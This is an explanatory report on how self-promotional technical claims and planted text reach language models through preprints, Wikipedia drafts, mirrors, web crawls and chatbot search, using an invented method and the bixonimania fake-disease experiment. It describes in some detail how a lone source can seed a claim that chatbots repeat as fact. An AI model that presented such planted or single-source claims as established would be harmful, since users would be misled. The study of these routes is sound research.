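# How self-promotional technical claims reach AI training data, and what models make of them

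## What are these claims, and how does a web page become training data?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can state from text on the public web. Some of that text is people's descriptions of their own inventions, such as an algorithm or a cheaper way to train neural networks. For a well-known invention, the web also has tests, criticism and textbook summaries by other people, but the inventor's account of an obscure one may be the only account available. A model trained on that account can describe the invention to users, who can't easily tell that the answer comes from one person with a stake in the invention.

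Researchers have studied most steps on this route one at a time. No known study follows a single obscure claim from first publication to a model's answer, so any account of the whole route has to combine findings from different studies and infer some of the links between them.

### What makes a claim self-promotional

The claims in this report are technical. Nearly all the text about them comes from people who stand to gain from them, and hardly anyone else has noticed them. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have a detailed public test of whether a subject has been noticed, which they call notability. A subject may have its own article when reliable sources with no tie to it have covered it in some depth. Press releases, autobiographies and the subject's own website do not count, and several publications by one author usually count as one source. A low-notability, self-promotional claim fails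 this test, but its author writes about it as though it had passed.

A self-promotional technical claim isn't necessarily fraudulent, because fraud requires an intention to deceive and most inventors believe in their inventions. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline treats a conflict as a fact about someone's situation rather than a judgment of their honesty, so an inventor who drafts an article on his own method has a conflict even if every sentence is true.

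Claims can also be inflated without dishonesty, when researchers tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters (its internal numbers) during training, with the usual choice, AdamW. Published papers had reported that AdamW's rivals trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Much of that advantage came from comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing one setting in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

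Deliberate disinformation is another category. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes people who exploit gaps in search results for ideological, economic or political ends. Inventors may also have an economic motive, but they usually believe what they want readers to believe. Disinformation and honest promotion still work in some of the same ways, so experiments with deliberately planted text are relevant to both.

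Self-promotional claims are hardest to distinguish from sound work that nobody has noticed yet. Wikipedia's editors describe their encyclopedia as a lagging indicator, because a subject becomes notable only after the outside world has taken notice of it. Every good idea therefore fails the notability test at first, when it looks just like a bad idea to outsiders. Self-promotional claims differ in how they are presented. A student who posts a paper saying that a trick worked once, on one small model, has made an obscure claim without overstating it. If the same student drafts an encyclopedia article about the trick before anyone else has tried it, the article makes the trick seem more established than it is.

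### Three questions inside "standing"

Standing here means how established a claim appears. It covers three separate questions: whether the method exists, meaning someone has described one under this name, whether the claim about it is correct, and whether the field considers it important.

The answers can differ even for a famous method. Muon, one of the optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested, clearly exists, and it matters to the field because the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, trained with a variant of it. Researchers still disagree about how much it speeds up training. Its proponents reported a twofold speedup, Wen and colleagues measured about 1.1 times at their largest model size, and *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters, given careful tuning.

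For an obscure claim, the answer to the first question is usually yes, with no evidence to support a yes to the other two. Writing a description down is enough to establish existence. Notability does not settle the rest, because it measures attention, and Wikipedia's editors distinguish notability from importance.

### An invented example: Ferrant averaging

The method "Ferrant averaging", its author and every page about it are invented here to illustrate the steps. Suppose its only author says that averaging saved copies of a model's weights (its adjustable numbers, also called parameters) in a particular way halves the compute, or amount of calculation, needed to train the model. The public record consists of one preprint (a paper on a public server without peer review), one Wikipedia draft that reviewers declined, one blog post, and ten copies of these texts on other sites.

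A mirror is a site that republishes another site's text, either word for word or reworded. Mirroring a Wikipedia draft is legal because the site's licence lets anyone copy and alter drafts, even for profit, as long as they credit Wikipedia's contributors. So a search for Ferrant averaging turns up thirteen pages, but by Wikipedia's way of counting they are all one source, the claimant, and there are no independent sources.

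The claim is plausible, since weight averaging is a real family of methods. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping) tests on a large shared benchmark whether weight averaging cuts training time. No one has tested Ferrant averaging this way.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, shows what a serious test would involve. Reflection's engineers try each proposed change on a series of models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. They fit a curve showing how the existing recipe's prediction error falls as compute rises, and use it to estimate how much compute that recipe would have needed to match the new one's result. Dividing that estimate by the compute the new recipe used gives a score, where 1 means no gain. A method that halves the compute should score 2, and keep scoring 2 as the models get larger. The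 engineers treat differences below 5 percent as noise, and they found little signal in models under half a billion parameters. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, warns that a method which helps a model of 100 million parameters may do nothing for one of 7 billion. If the evidence for Ferrant averaging came from one small model, it would be weak evidence that the method halves the compute for larger ones.

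If a user asks about the method, a fair answer would be that one person has proposed it, nobody else has tested it, and the field does not use it.

### From web page to model

The next step after publication is crawling, in which software visits web pages and stores them. The best-known collection is Common Crawl, a public archive run by a nonprofit and the raw material for most open training sets. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, including 0.7 billion addresses that the archive had never visited before. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, which summarises an investigation by *The Atlantic*, names the commercial developers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the archive's users.

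The standard first steps are collecting text, cleaning it and removing duplicates, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Many developers don't release their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for each stage of preparing the model's web text, starting from 104 Common Crawl releases.

| After this step | Web documents left |
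|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filtering | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Quality selection and mixing | 3.15 billion |

Text extraction removes the code behind a web page and keeps the words. This is harder for technical pages. Open tools often garble or drop mathematics and program code, so Reflection wrote its own extraction software. A page on Ferrant averaging could lose its equations but keep the sentence about halving the compute.

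The filtering rules then remove addresses on a blocklist, documents that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, common spam phrases, and anything not in English. None of these rules concerns whether a statement is true or who wrote it. Deduplication then removes identical or nearly identical documents. About one document in eighty remains, but this figure overstates how selective the process is, because the archive captures many pages repeatedly and most of what deduplication removes is those repeats. Reflection instead removes exact copies first (245 billion pages became 97 billion) and then filters each subject area separately.

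Next, a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents, ranks those that remain. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web text into 24 topics and 20 quality bands. Their example scheme drops the lowest 40 percent of a topic and includes the top 5 percent seven times. They then chose how much of each kind of text to use, a step called mixing. Web pages supplied 76.1 percent of the final mix, academic PDFs 13.6 percent, a dedicated set of papers from the preprint server arXiv 0.86 percent, and Wikipedia with its sister project Wikibooks 0.04 percent. The mix also gave science and software pages far more weight than their natural share of the web, which favours any technical claim that passed the earlier filters. The preprint on Ferrant averaging could also enter through more than one source. The arXiv set stops at April 2023, but the crawl for academic PDFs ran until December 2024.

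Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses this mix. The model learns to predict text by training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A shorter stage then uses another 100 billion selected tokens, including question-and-answer pairs that other models generated from Wikipedia and Reddit. The next stage uses long documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for solving tasks that a program can check.

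A web page can also reach a model without becoming training data. Many chatbots can search the web before answering, and the pages they fetch are added to the text the model reads. A chatbot could therefore base its answer on the blog post about Ferrant averaging even if no training set included that post.

### What next-word prediction rewards

During pretraining, the model sees a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the words "Ferrant averaging" are followed by "halves", a model that gave "halves" a probability of 1 percent gets a penalty of about 4.6, while one that gave it 90 percent gets about 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to make these penalties smaller. The penalty is calculated only from the probability the model gave to the token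 in the text, regardless of whether the sentence is true.

Pretraining produces a model of the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes this mathematically as fitting the model to the distribution of that text. A program that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless as a model of the text.

The objective might still favour truth indirectly, if truth were easier to predict. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the share of probability that went to the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution his error generator could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50 percent. When the errors were random,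 the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59 percent, and the smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share stayed between 43.5 and 48.8 percent at every size, and the shortfall below 50 came from the length of the answers. The correct solution did have a slight advantage over one false rule of a different design, so consistency does not always remove the preference for truth.

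These models are tiny and do school mathematics, but the claim about Ferrant averaging resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors, because all thirteen pages make the same statement. Krestnikov also used equal numbers of true and false documents, whereas an obscure claim never has as many documents disputing it as repeating it.

Learning to predict text can make a model somewhat sensitive to how reliable that text is. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses a toy setting where true statements tend to appear near other true ones and false statements near other false ones, so a model predicts better if it infers early whether a passage is trustworthy. This helps when a bad source shows signs of being unreliable, but not when a preprint gets its background section right and is wrong only in its headline result.

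Plausibility is also a weak guide to whether a claim is true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes models that swung during pretraining between tracking what is true and tracking what merely sounds true. A twofold saving sounds normal in this field. Wen and colleagues list the advertised speedups of ten optimizers, and eight of them are exactly twofold.

### Why obscure claims are a special case

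Golebiewski, then at Microsoft, coined "data void" in 2018 for search queries that turn up little or nothing. More broadly, a data void is a topic or search term with little or no reliable text about it. Golebiewski and boyd contrasted "basketball", which many people search for and write about, with "underwater basket weaving". Even a search company has difficulty policing voids. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found Google's low-quality warning on about 0.02 percent of result pages in its first sample, while a measure based on the average quality of the listed sites flagged roughly forty times as many. Researchers now apply the idea to chatbots that search, as in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026).

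The inventor of an obscure method coins its name and then writes everything that uses it, so a model finds no independent text about the claim. With Muon, a model can learn from the twofold claim, the lower figures of 1.1 and 1.4, and the arguments about tuning that explain the differences. Ferrant averaging has no such opposition, because testing a training method takes money and time, and a specialist who doubts an unknown preprint will normally move on without writing about it. The field's indifference is the best evidence about the method's importance, but it leaves no text for a model to learn from.

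## What happens to a promotional Wikipedia draft, and where does its text go?

Specialists can ignore an unknown preprint, but when an inventor submits a draft to Wikipedia, a volunteer with no stake in the method usually reads it and decides whether to accept it. The inventor has good reason to try. Wikify's *Why we're pulling back the curtain on AfC*, from the newsletter of the digital agency Lumino, says companies and executives badly want Wikipedia articles because an article makes its subject look credible and influences both Google's results and AI chatbots' answers.

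### Disclosure and submission

A conflict-of-interest draft is a proposed article by someone with a personal, professional or financial tie to its subject. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline strongly discourages such people from directly editing articles on the subject. Under the guideline, they should submit new articles through Articles for Creation (AfC), a queue where experienced editors review drafts, and should not review their own.

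The guideline expects anyone with a conflict of interest to disclose it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, requires paid editors, as a condition of using the site, to name whoever is paying them, the client, and any other relevant tie. The inventor of Ferrant averaging would have a financial conflict if he owned a company that sold the method.

Editors can disclose a conflict of interest on their user page, on the article's talk page (where editors discuss it), or in the short note saved with each change. These disclosures aren't part of the article's text. Wikipedia's rules against harassment also limit enforcement by forbidding editors to reveal who is behind an account. A reviewer who suspects that an anonymous author is the inventor can report the suspicion but can't publish the inventor's name.

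### What the reviewer decides

Wikipedia keeps drafts in a separate area from finished articles. *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process ...* (Samwalton9-WMF, 2025), an analysis by a Wikimedia Foundation staff member, lists three decisions a reviewer can make. The reviewer can accept the draft, which moves it in among the articles, or decline it for a stated reason, which leaves it where it is for the author to revise and resubmit. In clear-cut cases, the reviewer can reject it, which rules out resubmission. Administrators can also delete a blatantly promotional draft at any point, and they delete every draft that nobody has edited for six months. Any edit restarts the six months, so an author who keeps revising a declined draft can keep it online for years.

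For Ferrant averaging, the reviewer would find only the preprint and the blog post, and would decline the draft for lack of notability without needing to work out whether the method halves the compute. Few volunteers could work that out. In the 2015 *WikiProject report* in The Signpost, the Wikipedia editors' newspaper, one reviewer explained that drafts on subjects like physics and medicine can sit in the queue because it takes so long to learn enough to assess them.

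A reviewer who declines a draft is therefore judging the coverage of its subject. In May 2018, a reviewer declined a draft on the physicist Donna Strickland, saying its references did not show that she qualified for an article. That October she shared the Nobel Prize for research from the 1980s, and The Signpost (2018) reports that editors published a new article within 90 minutes of the announcement.

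### How many drafts get through

Estimates of the acceptance rate differ mainly because people use different denominators. The first three rows below come from Samwalton9-WMF's analysis and the last two from Lumino's audit of 1,009 drafts.

| Basis of the count | Period | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All drafts accepted or deleted in the year | 2024 | 10.4% |
| Reviews before a drive to clear the backlog | 2023 | about 16% |
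| Reviews during the drive | November 2023 | about 31% |
| Drafts that survived a first screening | Late 2025 | 27% |
| Drafts on technology companies that survived it | Late 2025 | 6% |

The first figure is low partly because it includes drafts that nobody submitted. In 2024, administrators deleted 104,986 drafts and reviewers accepted 12,209. Lumino's 27 percent is higher because its sample excluded obviously hopeless submissions. Lumino has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises clients on Wikipedia, but its figures, like the Foundation's, show that most drafts fail. Reviewers gave lack of notability as the main reason for over half of the declines. Neither source has a separate figure for technical methods, and drafts on technology companies are probably the nearest comparison.

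Reviewers told Samwalton9-WMF that acceptance rose during the drive because volunteers were more willing to review long or complicated drafts, and some good ones had been waiting. A technical draft may wait a long time whether or not it deserves an article.

The queue also became busier in 2025, with monthly submissions about 23 percent above the earlier average. The number of different drafts rose by only about 13 percent, so part of the increase came from resubmissions. Acceptances grew about as fast as declines, which suggests that the extra drafts were not unusually bad.

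Wikipedia has no continuous recent record of its backlog of drafts awaiting review, because it stopped collecting weekly figures in 2024 after disabling the software that charted them. An automated list, Wikipedia's *User:SDZeroBot/Pending AfC submissions*, showed 2,494 drafts in April 2025. A drive to review them brought the number below 500 by early June, but it then began to grow again. Wikify counted 219 reviewers in Lumino's sample, 11 of whom handled about 40 percent of the drafts.

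### Rules on AI-written text

Chatbots have made it much easier to write a draft that looks like an encyclopedia article. Wikipedia's editors responded in August 2025 by letting administrators delete certain AI-generated pages without the usual discussion, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported. In November they adopted a short guideline against using language models to create new articles from scratch.

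Wikipedia editors replaced the earlier rule with a much wider ban on March 20, 2026. The guideline now prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them to suggest refinements to their own writing or, under separate rules, to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and most supported the change. The German-language Wikipedia had already voted for its own comprehensive ban, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

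Wikipedia banned AI-generated content in large part because there was so much of it. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that more and more administrative reports concerned language models and "editors were being overwhelmed". In Lumino's sample, reviewers had raised concerns about AI in 16 percent of drafts. Among business drafts about technology, 40 percent showed evidence of AI writing. Reviewers later accepted thirteen of the drafts they had flagged for AI, so a revised AI draft can still become an article.

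The ban is weaker for drafts than for articles. Wikipedia's information page on large language models says editors should not paste raw model output into drafts either, but the page explains Wikipedia's practice and is not binding. The page also notes that the fast deletion rule seldom applies, because its conditions are narrow. Editors may deal with an AI-written article by moving it into the draft area, which takes the text out of the encyclopedia but leaves it on the site.

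By June 2026, Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content also let editors undo a series of edits without checking each one if the person who made them had an established history of AI use. Editors could propose deleting a page if that person was its only significant author, and an administrator could delete it after five days if nobody objected. Anyone who restored the material had to check its sources and take responsibility for it.

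A promotional draft is harder to recognise by its tone now that a chatbot can turn an advertisement into neutral-sounding prose. The notability test should be more reliable because it depends on sources, but a chatbot can invent those too, so the reviewer has to look them up. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales proposed using ChatGPT to give authors guidance on their drafts. When he tried it on one submission, it recommended press releases, against Wikipedia's rules, and suggested sources that did not exist. Editors rejected the idea, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal After ChatGPT Fails Basic Policy Test*.

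### Can a declined draft still reach a training set?

Wikipedia asks search engines not to list drafts. According to Wikipedia's *Controlling search engine indexing*, the software puts a "noindex" tag on every draft, and authors cannot switch it off. People can still find drafts with Wikipedia's own search box.

Editors rely on drafts being hidden from search results when they decide how strict to be. The essay *Drafts are not checked for notability or sanity* argues that drafts need not meet the notability standard at all, because most of Wikipedia's readers arrive through search engines, which don't show drafts. The argument is reasonable for human readers, but it doesn't cover software that collects pages to train models.

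Before requesting a page, a crawler reads the site's robots.txt file, which lists the parts of the site that automated visitors should stay out of. It finds a noindex tag only after fetching the page. Wikipedia's robots.txt mainly covers sensitive administrative pages, such as debates about deleting articles. Wikipedia's documentation mentions no robots.txt rule for drafts, which have only the noindex tag.

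Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so nothing in the published rules would stop it from fetching a draft. It is less clear whether the crawler would then keep the page, because the current answers do not mention noindex. An older version of the FAQ listed "nofollow", which concerns links, as the only tag of this kind that the crawler supports. Common Crawl's *What is a Crawler?* includes robots tags in a general list of ways for sites to opt out, but does not state that its own crawler acts on noindex. The likeliest reading is that Common Crawl would store a draft if it came across one.

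Common Crawl's crawler may rarely come across a Wikipedia draft, because it finds pages by following links and reading site maps, and it takes only a sample of each site. A draft with hardly any links pointing to it is easy to miss. Anyone could check Common Crawl's public index for a particular draft, but no known study has counted how many drafts the archive holds.

Wikipedia has put a nofollow tag on all its links to outside sites since 2007, and Common Crawl's crawler honours it. Links from the draft to the inventor's other pages, such as the preprint on Ferrant averaging, should therefore not lead the crawler there.

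Developers can also download all of Wikipedia instead of crawling it. Wikimedia publishes files that it describes as a complete copy of all its public wikis. The description does not mention drafts, but they are public pages, so they should be included. Wikimedia also publishes a smaller file of current pages, and its *Data dumps/FAQ* says that this file leaves out user pages and talk pages. Drafts are neither, so they are probably in the smaller file too.

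Most drafts are probably removed at the next step, when a program turns the download into plain text. One such program, wikipedia-cli, skips everything outside the article area, according to its documentation. Wikimedia's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, sells a ready-made feed. Its *API Data Dictionary* lists articles, files, templates and categories as the feed's contents and doesn't mention drafts. Most corpus builders write their own extraction scripts, but it is fairly safe to infer that they generally keep only articles, since someone who wants an encyclopedia has little reason to keep its unfinished pages.

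Copies on other sites could spread the text further, since they do not automatically carry Wikipedia's noindex tag. Wikify describes vendors who watch the queue for failed submissions, offer their services to the subject, and in some cases publish the draft on a lookalike domain. A crawler would treat that copy as an ordinary web page. The copying is documented, but no one has traced a copy of a declined technical draft into a model's training data. Deleting the original would not remove the copies, or the text in monthly downloads that Wikimedia had already released.

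### A sentence in an accepted article

Reviewers turn down most drafts of new Wikipedia articles, and Novem Linguae notes in *Differences between AFC and NPP reviewing* that a second group of volunteers checks the ones they accept. Some weak drafts do get through. For example, Lumino found an accepted article on a Georgian businessman that cited three sources, none of them media coverage. But an inventor who could get promotional text into Wikipedia only through a new article would usually fail.

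An inventor can also add a sentence to an existing article. Suppose he writes in an article on training neural networks that Ferrant averaging halves the compute, and cites his preprint in a footnote. The notability requirement applies only to article topics, so his sentence doesn't have to meet it, and the edit doesn't pass through Articles for Creation. In its conflict of interest guideline, Wikipedia asks people in his position to propose such changes on the talk page, but this is only a request, and he can normally make the edit himself.

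The guideline allows editors to cite their own work within reason if it is relevant and meets the content rules. It treats citing oneself many times and no other researchers as a form of spam, but a single self-citation is harder to object to. Another editor may still remove the sentence it supports because the source is weak or because the sentence gives an untested method too much prominence. Somebody has to notice the problem first, though, and few readers of a technical article may know enough to do so.

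If the sentence survives, its route into training data is much better documented than the draft's. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* describes Wikipedia as present in nearly every open training corpus. The dataset, which Wikimedia updated in May 2026, includes all 7.6 million articles in the English edition and is free to download. Search engines can also index articles older than 90 days. If an editor later deletes the sentence, it remains in any copy Wikimedia made while the sentence was in the article.

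The footnote is less likely to survive. Wikimedia Enterprise says that most corpus builders flatten an article into plain prose, which loses the references and the record of who made each revision. It has an interest in stressing this because it offers a version that keeps them. A person reading the article on Ferrant averaging could follow the footnote and see that the inventor was the only source, but the training text would contain just the statement that the method halves the compute, in the same plain style as the established facts around it.

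Any disclosure of the inventor's interest would be lost in the same way, because it would not be in the article itself. In 2012, a Munich court held that when companies edit Wikipedia to influence customers, the edits are covert advertising and violate European fair-trading law. It also found that human readers cannot be expected to search user pages and talk pages for an editor's corporate ties. A reader who did search could at least find a disclosure there, but those pages would be missing from the training data of a model trained only on the extracted article.

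## How does a preprint deposit make an untested claim look established?

The footnote in the invented Wikipedia sentence leads to a preprint, which readers outside the field can easily mistake for a journal article. Both have an abstract, a methods section, tables and numbered references, and usually a permanent identifier. Preprint servers label preprints as unreviewed, but anyone who cites one can leave out the label.

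### What servers check

Preprint servers check much less than journals do. On arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, volunteer moderators check that a submission fits its subject category and has the form of a research paper. New authors may also need an endorsement from an established author. Zenodo, CERN's repository for all fields, accepts datasets and software as well as papers. Like SSRN, OSF and Preprints.org, it does not require peer review. None of these servers repeats an author's experiments, so a preprint on Ferrant averaging could appear with its central claim untested.

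Preprint servers have good reasons for checking so little. According to a post on Bucknell University's engineering website, preprints let researchers build on each other's work almost in real time, and anyone can read them without a journal subscription. Open servers also let an inventor with no university post put his method where specialists will find it. Specialists can't test a method until they can read a description of it, so a server that required independent tests first would shut out good new ideas along with bad ones.

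AI writing tools have made this openness harder to maintain. According to a study reported by The Next Web, about one paper in 2,828 cited at least one work that doesn't exist in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. Moderators need what arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, calls "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", CERN Courier (2026) reports. The announcement, which 404 Media quotes, gives as examples invented references and the chatbot's remarks to the author, such as a note to fill in a table with real numbers. A section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal. Research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times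 Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

Even perfect enforcement would catch only careless authors. If the inventor of Ferrant averaging checks his references and deletes the chatbot's remarks, he can still claim, based on one small experiment, that his method halves the compute.

### What a DOI certifies

Most servers give each deposit a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to a record with the document's title, authors, date and current web address. The server registers the code and agrees to keep the address up to date, so that readers can still find the paper if its page moves.

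A DOI therefore helps answer only the first of the three questions about standing, whether the thing exists, and even then it shows only that a document about the thing exists. A paper can get a DOI without anyone checking its claims. But journal articles have DOIs too, so an outsider may well take a DOI as a sign of formal publication.

The records also help citation indexes find deposits. Google Scholar lists preprints alongside journal articles and counts citations that appear in preprints. If the preprint on Ferrant averaging had three citations, they could come from three research groups that used the method or from three more papers by its inventor.

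Developers collect preprints for training as well, as they did for Olmo 3.

### An invented eye condition

The best-known test of how a preprint can help an empty claim used a fictional disease called bixonimania. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it with her team in 2024, and the journal *Nature* reported the experiment on April 7, 2026. Unlike the technical claims that inventors promote, which are mostly sincere, bixonimania was a medical claim that the team knew was false and wanted people to discover was fake. As with those claims, though, one small group wrote all the early text about it.

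In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains why she invented the disease. She was teaching medical students about language models and found that few knew where the training data came from. She wanted an example they could trace from a loose mention of a condition to a chatbot's diagnosis. The disease's supposed symptoms were sore eyes and pink eyelids, and its supposed cause was blue light from screens.

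The team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on Preprints.org, a server that the publisher MDPI supports, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Osmanovic Thunström thought the blog posts might reach the chatbots, but she assumed that somebody would filter out the preprints.

Both preprints are full of jokes. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, has a name that translates roughly as "lying loser", and his listed university doesn't exist. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) reports 92 percent accuracy in its results section and calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". It names the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as its funder and thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise.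 The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes a randomised trial on "fifty made-up individuals".

A specialist could have rejected the papers for their scientific errors without noticing the jokes. Both define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red. The trial sorts patients into skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which only has types I to VI. Random assignment should have made its two groups similar, but before the experiment started, one used screens and similar devices for 8.5 hours a day and the other for 5.5.

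The abstracts have far fewer warnings. The first contains no admission that the paper is invented, and it gives a prevalence of about 1 in 90,000 alongside the accuracy figure. The main clue in the second is the strange skin types. A person who read only the abstracts, or a program that retrieved only them, would have missed the plainest admissions.

The reference lists made it look as if other researchers had already studied the disease, which a blog post rarely does. The first preprint has ten references. Several are about machine learning in dermatology, and three are about bixonimania itself: a case study, a set of guidelines from an international task force, and an FAQ from the Bixonimania Research Foundation. The FAQ reference links to a Medium post and has "Fictional Reference" written after it. The second preprint has nine references, three of them with bixonimania in the title. A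 reader skimming these lists would see what looked like a small research field with its own institutions, when the only source for the disease was one team in Gothenburg.

Preprints.org posted the first paper eleven days after the team submitted it and the second after two days. Its pages stated that the papers had not been peer-reviewed. Any screening before posting did not stop a paper with a confession in its results section.

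### What the chatbots answered

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's account of *Nature*'s report. OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition. The AI search engine Perplexity put its prevalence at one person in 90,000, according to the Argentine newspaper La Nación (2026).

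These answers vary in how strongly they suggest that the planted text had reached the chatbots. Some of the questions named the disease, and a chatbot may produce a plausible description of a disease even if the name appears in none of its sources. Copilot's phrase would fit almost any obscure illness. Gemini's answer is stronger evidence because the word "bixonimania" doesn't suggest blue light, although a question might have. Perplexity's figure is the strongest evidence because it exactly matches the first preprint's abstract, but it could have come from Medium, where the team's first post was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?"

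Other questions described only the symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then asked about screen use, then moved on to other kinds of discoloration. They suggested bixonimania, the invented disease, only after she had ruled out the rest. This is a milder failure than the headlines imply, though a patient with an unexplained symptom might well continue the conversation that far.

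The chatbots were still inconsistent two years later. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that when *Nature* asked ChatGPT in March 2026, it called bixonimania "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it described the disease as real. OpenAI replied that its models had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. All these accounts quote individual answers, so they show that chatbots sometimes presented the disease as real, but not how often.

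### Training or search?

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl, on the assumption that chatbots repeat what is in the archive. Given the dates, the archive is unlikely to be the source of the earliest answers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 16, 2024 | First blog post about bixonimania |
| April 13, 2024 | Copilot calls it a rare condition |
| April 15, 2024 | Team submits the first preprint |
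| April 26, 2024 | Preprints.org posts it |
| May 6, 2024 | Preprints.org posts the second preprint |
| November 27, 2024 | A journal article cites the second preprint |
| March 30, 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| April 7, 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| April 10, 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second preprint |

The date of Copilot's answer comes from Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*, a weak source for such an important detail. If it is right, Copilot described the disease four weeks after the first blog post. Developers normally need months to crawl the web, prepare the text, train a model and release it, but Copilot could search the web and so could have retrieved the blog post directly. Osmanovic Thunström mentions that chatbots now take in live information.

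The change in ChatGPT's answers in March 2026 also doesn't show whether it had learned the disease from the preprints. A model's weights stay the same between conversations, but its search results can change, and chatbots also vary their answers at random. OpenAI could have trained a model on the preprints by then, but only a test with search switched off could show what the model had learned from them.

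Copilot gave its answer before anyone had posted a paper, which also weakens the popular explanation that the chatbots presented bixonimania as real because it appeared in scholarly papers. The experiment can't separate the effect of preprints from that of blog posts, because the team used both to describe the same disease. To separate them, the team would have needed to invent at least two diseases, describe one only in blog posts and the other only in preprints, and ask the chatbots the same questions about both.

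### How the disease entered a journal

There is better evidence that the preprint's form misled people. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), three dermatologists at a teaching hospital in India studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. Patients with severe discoloration averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild discoloration. While discussing screens, the dermatologists wrote that bixonimania was "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, and cited the second preprint. The peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published their article.

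The disease looked more established in the article than in the preprint. The preprint's abstract ended by calling for more research into the mechanism, but the dermatologists wrote in the article that such research was already "underway". They also treated a disease of pink eyelids as a form of one that their own introduction defines by brown patches. It is hard to believe that anyone had read the preprint closely, given that its title, which the article's reference list prints in full, ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design".

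Osmanovic Thunström links such citations to researchers' growing reliance on AI tools to find references. That may have happened here, but the article gives no direct evidence of how the reference was found. One of the dermatologists might instead have searched for blue light and eyelids and read an abstract.

She also believes that the article made chatbots treat the disease as more real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. The published accounts don't compare chatbots' answers before and after November 2024, so this remains a guess, though a reasonable one. The 250 patients examined for the article were real, but everything it said about bixonimania came from the preprint. The article therefore added one more document, in a more reputable publication, but no independent evidence about the disease.

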